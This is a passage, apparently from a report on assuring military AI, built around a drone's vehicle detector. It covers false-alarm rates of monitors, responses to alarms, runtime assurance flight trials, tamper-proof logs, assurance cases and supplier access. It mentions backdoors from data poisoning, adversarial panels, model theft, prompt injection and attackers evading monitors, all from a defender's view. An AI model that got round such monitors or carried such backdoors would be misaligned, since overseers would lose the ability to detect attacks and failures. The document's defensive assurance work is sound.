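Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is hostile, and a monitor catches 95% of hostile inputs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are hostile and the monitor flags 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 99,900, or 999. The share of alarms that are real is

95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 9%

A supplier could describe this monitor as "95% effective", and its operators would still find that ten alarms in eleven were false.

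If the software checks one frame a second during eight hours of flying and wrongly flags 1% of them, it gives about 288 false alarms in 28,800 checks, or one every 100 seconds. Researchers compare methods at a setting that flags 5% of familiar images, which would give 1,440 false alarms in the same period. Few operators would keep checking so many alarms carefully. Singh describes engineers who start to ignore or switch off their monitors because of false alarms.

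The ministry can set the threshold according to how many alarms its analysts can review. If an analyst needs a minute for each alarm and can spare half an hour a day, the monitor may give about 30 false alarms in 28,800 checks, or 0.1%. Suppose that at this stricter threshold the monitor catches only 80% of hostile inputs. Then 44% of alarms are real, but 20 of every 100 hostile inputs get through instead of five. The right threshold depends on how much harm one missed input could do, so commanders should help to set it.

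The share of alarms that are real also depends on how often the enemy attacks. If one input in ten is hostile during an assault, 91% of alarms from the original monitor are real. Operators who have dismissed alarms throughout a quiet month may keep dismissing them during an assault. One remedy is to change the instructions with the threat level, so that an analyst reviews alarms in a batch in a quiet week and the operator responds to each one during an assault.

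Suppliers sometimes reduce false alarms by raising an alarm only after several flagged frames in a row. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so a shadow that triggers a false flag in one frame will probably trigger another in the next. Multiplying the rates, which turns a 1% false alarm rate into one in a million over three frames, is valid only if errors are independent. The supplier should instead measure the improvement on recorded flights.

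For a drift chart, the equivalent figure is the average time between false alarms when nothing has changed. With the settings in the example, and independent, normally distributed scores, a chart that detects only rises gives a false alarm about every 11 months. A fleet of 50 drones with one chart each would therefore produce about one a week. *KAISEN* advises users to fix the acceptable rate in advance, calibrate the chart on data from the place of use, and recalibrate when the population changes. The drone's chart therefore needs new calibration data when the unit moves to another region. Someone must first check that data for signs of attack, or the software will treat any attack in it as normal.

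### What happens after an alarm

An alarm achieves nothing unless the system or its operator then does something different. *Measuring Robustness*, a discussion card for project teams made with Dstl, suggests that a system facing interference should switch to a predefined safe mode or refer the problem to a person. In practice, the supplier has four options:

| Response | For the drone | Main drawback |
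|---|---|---|
| Fail safe | The software removes the boxes and the drone flies home | The unit loses its reconnaissance |
| Reduced mode | The boxes stay on the screen, marked as unreliable, and no other system acts on them | Operators may ignore the mark |
| Hand over to a person | An analyst watches the plain video | The analyst needs time and a working link |
| Simpler verified controller | A basic autopilot takes over from AI flight software | It can fly the drone but can't find tanks |

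When a monitor raises an alarm, stopping is the natural choice for a factory robot, but an enemy gains something whenever a military drone goes home. If every alarm sent the drone home, the enemy could remove it from the mission by triggering false alarms. After a single odd image, the drone should usually continue in a reduced mode. Flying home makes more sense if the software no longer matches its recorded hash, because then nobody can vouch for the detector's reports.

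Handing over to a person works only if that person is ready. If a column of tanks stays in view for 20 seconds and an analyst who was doing something else needs 15 to understand the picture, the analyst has five seconds left to find the tanks. The UK Ministry of Defence calls for training that includes edge cases which force users back to older ways of working. The supplier should time the handover in a trial with ordinary operators and alarms they do not expect.

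The document model's software could respond to an alarm in similar ways. It could take away the model's tools, so that the model can only read and write text, or set the suspect document aside for an analyst. Reviewing these documents would take little of analysts' time if there were three a day, but a great deal if there were 300.

### Runtime assurance in aviation

Aviation engineers have developed the fourth option furthest. In runtime assurance, a complex controller that nobody can fully verify flies the aircraft, while a simpler program switches to a verified backup controller if the aircraft approaches a safety limit. *GURU* (2026) traces the pattern to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the aim is to limit what the learned controller can do, without having to prove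 that it always behaves well.

The standards body ASTM International has a standard for runtime monitoring in aircraft, F3269, last revised in 2021. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) describes this approach and explains that the monitor needs trustworthy inputs and that, where failure could be catastrophic, engineers must develop it to aviation's highest level of assurance. An altitude check can meet that level, but many monitors for unfamiliar inputs are themselves built with machine learning, so they raise the same doubts as the model they check.

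The best published flight trial took place at Edwards Air Force Base in California in September 2024. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, put a runtime assurance program called Guardrails on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. The program repeatedly calculates what would happen if the aircraft began its backup manoeuvre now, which is a level turn through 180 degrees. From the smallest safety margin during that manoeuvre, it sets a number λ between 0 and 1 and blends two commands:

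command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

Far from any limit, the backup's weight, λ, is close to 0 and the pilot has full control. Suppose that near a boundary λ is 0.7, the pilot commands a roll towards the boundary at 20 degrees a second, and the backup commands a roll away at 10. The combined command is 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10 = −1 degree a second, so the aircraft starts to roll gently away. Older systems switch completely to the backup, which is simpler but more abrupt.

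In five flights, a pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. Guardrails completed all 14 test points, and the aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and out of the forbidden airspace. It exceeded the g-limits by fractions of a g, because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the program's model assumed. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit.

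This is good evidence for the method, with reservations. The mathematical guarantee applies to a simplified aircraft, which the program treats as a single point flying without wind. Guardrails supervised a human pilot, not an AI. Singletary also runs a company that sells this kind of technology.

Trials with AI in control have been more limited. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports a simulation in which runtime assurance supervised a neural network flying a detailed model of the same jet towards another aircraft. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) reports tests with small real drones that imitated the motion of spacecraft. A neural network controlled the drones, and runtime assurance enforced limits on their position and speed.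 When AI flew the X-62A itself, safety pilots on board were the backup. Edwards Air Force Base says that they could disengage the AI independently and did not have to use the safety switch.

On the reconnaissance drone, runtime assurance could keep the aircraft between 100 and 400 metres and inside its assigned area, even if AI flight software steered it badly. Runtime assurance can't do the same for the vehicle detector, because no simple, verified program can recognise tanks. The nearest substitute is a second detector or a person, and neither comes with a proof. A second detector should at least have a different design. *GURU* cites experience from nuclear power stations, where the main worry is faults shared by every identical copy of the software, and the established defence is to use different designs.

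### Lost links and small computers

Some of these checks happen on the ground, where analysts can compare the drone's reports with other sources. If the radio link fails, those checks stop and nobody can take over from the detector, so the aircraft needs a rule it can follow on its own. It might store its detections, stop sending them automatically to other systems, and fly home if the link does not return within a set time. The supplier should test this rule while a monitor alarm is active, since an enemy who interferes with the camera may also jam the radio.

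When a day has no images, the drift software should leave its running sum unchanged and report the missing day. If it treats the day as one with normal scores, the sum will fall and the alarm will come later.

The drone has little spare computing power. The Mahalanobis distance takes fairly little computation because the detector has already calculated the features. With 1,024 features, the matrix it uses has about a million entries, or 4 megabytes at ordinary precision, and each calculation takes roughly a million multiplications, far fewer than the detector needs. Running a second full-size detector would roughly double the computing, so the supplier might run it on every tenth frame and accept a slower warning. Singletary and colleagues chose their blending method partly because it needs less calculation than the alternatives, and an earlier version brought a small four-rotor drone from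 over 100 km/h to a stop at a virtual fence. The supplier should measure the monitor's delay on the real onboard computer, with the detector running at full load.

### Logs, incidents and the next exercise

When an alarm turns out to be real, investigators need to know what the system was doing. For each alarm, the log should contain the detector's version, the score and threshold, a short piece of video, the operator's response and the outcome. It should also contain a random sample of frames that raised no alarm, because missed attacks won't appear in a log of alarms alone. Hostile inputs are so rare that this sample may not include any, so the unit can also test the monitor directly each month by flying over one of its own vehicles with a test panel on it and recording whether the monitor responds.

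The log needs protection against tampering and capture. If each entry includes a hash of the previous one, an investigator can tell when someone has changed or removed an entry in the middle. The drone can also radio the latest entry number to the ground while it has a link, which helps the investigator detect missing entries at the end. If the drone encrypts entries with a public key and the private key stays at the base, an enemy who captures the drone can't read the log to learn where it has been.

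IDM reports that since June 2026 the Australian manual has included a control under which organisations securely delete the prompts and outputs of a language model chat session when someone removes the session. Deleting them protects secrets but could also destroy the evidence of a prompt injection. Before the system enters service, the ministry should decide which records go to a separate, protected log and how long they stay there.

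The ministry also has to decide what counts as an incident. If the detector labels a tank as a lorry, that should count even if an analyst notices in time, because another analyst might miss the error. Kapusta and colleagues say the people responsible should establish the cause, limit the harm, prevent a repeat and tell others who depend on the system. They also recommend collecting reports from operators separately from the automatic monitoring. An operator may report that the detector behaves oddly near a quarry, for example, months before the problem appears in the monitoring data.

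Before its next exercise, the red team should receive the confirmed attacks, the alarms nobody could explain, and a list of places where the drone now flies but the team has never tested it. The supplier can add each confirmed attack to the set it runs automatically on every new version. An attacker who knows about a monitor may be able to avoid it, so the red team needs to test the monitors as well as the model. Its report should give the time from the first hostile input to the alarm, and from the alarm to the response by the operator or the software.

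## Putting the evidence together for acceptance

When the detector is ready for acceptance, the ministry may hold a data ledger, a backdoor scan, a red-team report, a laboratory report on captured hardware and a monitoring plan. Each covers one part of the problem, and none is enough on its own to decide whether to put the drone into service. An assurance case is the written argument that connects these documents to a decision.

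### How an assurance case is built

An assurance case starts from a single top claim. Kapusta and colleagues proposed a framework for the US Department of Defense in 2025 that uses the same top claim for every AI system: within its defined scope, the system will do what it is meant to do, without unacceptable risk, for as long as it is in service. This claim is too broad to test directly, so the developer divides it into narrower claims until a test, a record or a calculation can support each one, and explains why the narrower claims together establish the broad one.

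The case also has to list its assumptions and open doubts. For the drone, the evidence includes 60 passes on which the red team's printed panels failed. It is an assumption that the enemy's panels will be no better. If nobody flew with a low sun behind the column, the drone's performance in that light is an open doubt.

Engineers have long written such cases for machinery whose failure can kill, and researchers have extended the method to software and AI. *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024), written for CETaS, describes cases that developers set out as flowcharts. Because a full chart takes so much work, researchers have suggested argument patterns, ready-made outlines for common goals that developers adapt to each system. Powell and Oswald think the method puts pressure on suppliers to back up their claims and makes clear which evidence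 supports which claim. But the charts are hard to read, and they differ so much that buyers struggle to compare products.

Kapusta and colleagues divide the work into three phases. First, the developer describes the system, writes the claims, and settles what evidence each claim needs and how reviewers will accept the case. Next, testers assess the system and engineers improve it until the people responsible accept the top claim. Monitoring and repeat assessments then continue for as long as the system is in use. Agreeing the standard of evidence in advance prevents a supplier from choosing an easier one after seeing the results. However, the framework sets no acceptable level of risk or performance and assigns no roles, so a project could follow every step and still accept weak evidence.

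### A short case for the vehicle detector

The top claim for the drone might be that version 4 of the detector lets a unit find enemy columns despite the attackers in the threat model, at a risk the commander has accepted. The claim would be limited to daylight, distances between 100 and 400 metres, and farmland without snow. The table divides the claim into four branches.

| Branch | Claim | Main evidence | Assumption | Open doubt |
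|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | The detector has no backdoor that hides or mislabels vehicles | Signed data ledger; a check of 1,500 labels; a backdoor scan | The checkers can recognise a false label | The supplier has no records for the base model's photographs |
| Adversarial inputs | With up to 2 m² of printed panel per vehicle, a column of five gets past unreported on at most one pass in 20 | 60 passes, ten at each of six sites, with the column reported every time | The enemy's panels are no better than the red team's | Nobody flew with a low sun |
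| Model theft | An enemy who captures a drone needs more than 60 days to recover the model | Four specialists tried for 60 days and failed | The enemy has no better team or equipment | Nobody has tested the supplier's servers as thoroughly |
| Monitoring | The unit learns of an attack in time to look for vehicles by other means | Trial flights over a test panel, with response times | Operators act on alarms | A different panel may raise no alarm |

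A reviewer would probably start with the 60 passes. With ten passes at each site, a correlation of just 0.1 between passes at the same site raises the limit from 5% to about 9%. The supplier can either claim 9% or fly ten passes at each of 12 sites, which would bring the limit back below 5%.

The reviewer should then ask how much the red team knew. If it saw only the detector's outputs, the panel result holds only while the model stays secret, so the second branch depends on the third. The evidence for secrecy covers 60 days, so the panel result would be weak evidence after that.

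The branches may also leave out a way for the detector to fail. In the supplier's original test, it missed all 20 vehicles under one kind of netting. An enemy who put that netting on every tank could hide them from the detector without a backdoor, printed panel or stolen model. The top claim could therefore be false even if all three attack claims were true. The supplier has to add a branch for ordinary camouflage or state that the top claim excludes it.

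Small doubts also add up. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each of the three attack claims, and the doubts are unrelated, the chance that all three are true is

0.95³ ≈ 86%

The reviewer would have to be about 98% sure of each branch to be 95% sure of all three. These percentages are judgements, so they are useful mainly as a warning against treating three fairly good branches as a very good case. Monitoring can make up for some of the doubt, but not for doubt about a backdoor that hasn't been triggered.

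### The CETaS system card

Powell and Oswald propose a form, called a system card, in place of a flowchart. They interviewed 28 people from government, industry and universities in 2023 and held a workshop with 11 industry representatives. One government interviewee complained that people could just write an opinion on a model card. Powell and Oswald therefore ask for evidence behind each claim on the system card. Ideally the supplier and the agency fill it in together, and other people assess it.

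The card has six parts: a summary, the mission and legal basis, the supply chain, performance and security, ethics, and plans for monitoring and review. The supply chain part records which organisation carried out each stage of development, with a contact at each, and where the data, hardware, computing power and models came from. Supporting evidence can include reports of government visits to the supplier and an assessment of whether its other customers raise security concerns. For the drone, the labelling firm would have its own entry, which might prompt someone to visit the firm.

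In the card's security section, Powell and Oswald ask suppliers for all available evidence, such as compliance with standards and with guidance from the National Cyber Security Centre, red-team reports, data storage plans, and use of MITRE's ATLAS. They also ask for details of remaining security risks "where possible", but not for what access the red team had or which attacks failed, so a supplier could attach a report that gives neither. They present this section as a first attempt because they found that methods for documenting AI security needed much more research. They also wanted a set of approved test methods and some completed example cards, but left these to later work.

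Forms are easier to compare than flowcharts, and an empty box is easy to spot. But a reader could study every box without realising that the panel result depends on the model staying secret. Powell and Oswald treat the completed card as the assurance case, but for the drone it would be safer to attach a page of argument that connects the boxes.

### What a reviewer should find

| The reviewer should find | Sign of weak evidence |
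|---|---|
| A claim that names the attacker, the conditions and the tolerable loss | "Robust to attack" |
| The model version behind each result | Results from an earlier version |
| The red team's access, time and budget | No stated access level |
| Tests by people whom the developer neither employs nor directs | Tests run only by the developer |
| Tests the system failed, with repairs and retests | No failed tests |
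| Origins of the data and base model, with the gaps marked | Missing records described as "no known issues" |
| Measured rates of missed attacks and false alarms for each monitor | A list of the monitor's features |
| Open doubts, and what each one means for users | A section on remaining risk with nothing in it |
| The person who accepts the remaining risk, and until when | No named owner |

Some of these signs are more serious than others. If the access level is missing, the reviewer can ask the red team for it the same day. Results from an earlier version may still count if the supplier explains what changed and has rerun the recorded attacks. If only the developer has tested the system, the ministry needs new tests, which could take weeks. Without a named owner, the review should stop, because nobody has the authority to accept the case.

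A report with no failures also deserves suspicion. A capable red team usually finds something, so a clean report suggests that the tests were easy or that someone left out the bad results. The reviewer can check for omissions by comparing the report with the test plan written before the exercise. If the plan lists 14 tests and the report covers 11, the supplier should produce the results of the other three.

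### Who accepts the remaining risk

A person must make the acceptance decision, informed by the assurance case. In Britain, the ethical risk rating determines how senior that person must be. The UK Ministry of Defence bases the rating on residual risk, the risk that remains if the controls work as intended. A project that relies on a monitor can therefore receive a lower rating and need approval only from a less senior official. The reviewer should ask what the rating would be without the monitor. If it would rise from moderate to severe, the monitor needs as much testing as the detector.

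These approval levels cover only ethical risk. Missing a column of tanks is also an operational risk, which the ministry manages under its general risk policy. A project team could get ethical approval for the drone even if nobody has accepted the operational risk that it will sometimes miss a column.

Acceptance should be specific enough for someone to check later. For example, a commander might accept, until 30 June, that a column with printed panels could pass unreported on up to 9% of flights, provided that the unit also watches the main roads by other means. An entry that reads only "Residual risk: low" would give the unit none of these details.

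Some approvers may avoid this responsibility. Powell and Oswald report concern that approvers would be reluctant to answer for a system that no one person fully understands. One interviewee suggested that a board of technical, legal and ethical specialists advise a single senior officer. This is better than having the board decide jointly, because one person remains answerable, but advisory boards may not have time to review every system.

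When a project hands an AI system to another defence organisation, that organisation's Responsible AI Senior Officer must understand and accept the risk of using it. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024) record 18 of these officers. techUK's *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* (2026), a guest article, reports more than 400 AI initiatives across the ministry. That is an average of about 22 per officer, so other people will have to do most of the detailed review.

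An acceptance should lapse on a fixed date, and some events should end it sooner. Apart from changes to the model, sensors or prompts, these include:

- a new use, region or operating unit;
- a new processor or operating system on the aircraft;
- a confirmed attack, or the loss of a drone over enemy territory;
- news of a backdoor in the base model or of an attack that works on it.

The ministry already requires a fresh ethical risk assessment when a change in a project's scope or outputs alters its risks. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable limits, the unit must stop using it until officials at the right level have reviewed it. CSIS wants contracts to specify what prompts a decision on retraining and who makes it. The same clause could require a security review, for instance whenever analysts confirm three missed columns in a month.

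### When a supplier keeps the model closed

A supplier may refuse to hand over its parameters or training data because they are trade secrets or because it is worried about copyright. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that visibility can be limited for good reasons and recommends finding other ways to understand the system well enough.

An independent test site is usually the best alternative. Testers work with the full model on computers that the supplier or a neutral host controls, and take away only their results. This gives the ministry white-box evidence without holding the model. The ministry should choose the testers itself and compare hashes to make sure the model the testers attacked is the one it will receive.

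CSIS recommends placing the parameters, training data and configuration files in escrow, where a neutral third party holds a copy that the ministry can recover if the supplier fails or refuses access. CSIS also proposes step-in rights, which would let the ministry take over the service, and minimum notice before a supplier withdraws or changes it. These terms protect the supply of the system but provide no evidence about attacks if the copy stays sealed. Powell and Oswald suggest using escrow for audits as well. For the drone, the contract could let testers open the copy before acceptance, attack the model and confirm that they can rebuild a working detector from the files.

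The ministry can fill some of the gaps with other contract terms that require spot checks, a saved copy of the system whenever it causes harm, and a list of bought-in components and the countries where the computing takes place. A warranty is weaker because it may bring compensation after a backdoor causes damage but does not help anyone find the backdoor. Powell and Oswald caution that incomplete knowledge may be unacceptable in national security even with a warranty.

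If the ministry can test only the model's outputs, the case for acceptance should be narrower. It might support using a language model to sort captured documents that an analyst then reads in full, but not using the model's summaries in place of the documents.

The last option is to refuse the product. Under JSP 936, the ministry must not adopt AI when the difficulty of assuring it creates too much risk. The threat of refusal is credible to a company selling a vehicle detector, because it probably has competitors. It is much less credible to one of the few companies with a frontier model, particularly when the ministry's leaders have asked for the most advanced models at every classification level.

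A country that cannot evaluate a system itself has to rely on the vendor, as the techUK article points out. The article cites the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon as a failure of assurance. That is only partly convincing, because the two sides also disagreed about which uses to allow, and no test could have settled that.

### The shortage of assessors

Britain has few independent testers who know defence. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) drew on 15 interviews with officials and assurance companies between August and October 2025. The interviewees saw "pockets of excellence" in defence but described its AI assurance as immature overall. The intelligence agencies were further ahead, because they adopted AI early and built their own teams when there was hardly a market to buy from.

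The work needs people who understand machine learning, law and military operations, and both the companies and the ministry are short of them. Some buyers do not know what evidence they can ask a supplier for. Assurance companies have no recognised certificate to show that their work is good, and official guidance is often too general for them to know what to test against. Many of these companies concentrate on frontier AI, while the armed forces need tests for a much wider range of systems, including the drone's detector.

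Demand is weak as well. Contracts are short, procurement is slow, and much of the money for autonomous systems in defence was not due until 2027. One interviewee said that colleagues saw assurance as "standing still and thinking about the problem". These shortages reinforce each other because buyers who cannot identify a good company keep the work in-house, and companies without steady customers have little reason to pay for security clearances and test sites.

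Fifteen interviews are enough to identify problems but too few to measure how common they are. The study was also meant to help the market grow, and the companies interviewed would benefit if it did. Its findings are still credible because officials, who would be paying, described many of the same gaps.

One official hoped that the government would set the criteria, companies would test against them, and the government would then check the result. That would suit the drone, but the ministry would first have to publish the criteria. Civil certification may come sooner. techUK's *One year on* describes a consortium, chaired by the computing institute BCS, that is working to professionalise AI assurance. CSIS suggests that the ministry accept a future civil certificate as a first qualification and add its own requirements. Until such a certificate exists, it would make sense to reserve the few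 qualified testers for the systems an enemy would gain most from attacking.

### Whether assurance cases favour the supplier

Critics object that an assurance case invites one-sided argument because its author starts from the desired conclusion and looks for evidence to support it. Kapusta and colleagues define an assurance case as an argument that demonstrates a claim to be true, which leaves no obvious place for evidence that it is false. In their process, the developer keeps testing and improving the system until the case is accepted, and no step covers giving up. Powell and Oswald heard that assurance can become rubber-stamping and create a false sense of security. Some decision-makers had stopped using the word "assurance" for that reason.

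In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and that a widespread belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway had undermined work on the case.

Defenders of assurance cases reply that independent challenge and a record of counter-evidence can correct the bias. For each claim, someone outside the project asks what result would have disproved it and whether anyone looked for that result. The case then lists every objection, the supplier's answer, and whether the challenger accepts that answer. In the drone's assurance case, the netting would be among the first objections listed.

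Independent review helps, but it is not enough by itself. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave criticised that adviser too. An outside reviewer needs enough time, access to the raw results and the power to order another test. The ministry can also check the reviewers by giving them a practice case with deliberate faults, such as a result from the wrong version or a missing test, and counting how many they find.

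Dropping the assurance case would not remove the bias. The supplier would still choose which results to present, and the ministry would have to look for gaps across a dozen separate reports. The objection is strongest when reviewers read only the argument. A reviewer who asked to see the 100 images that the detector missed in its original test would find 20 with the same netting, probably within an hour.
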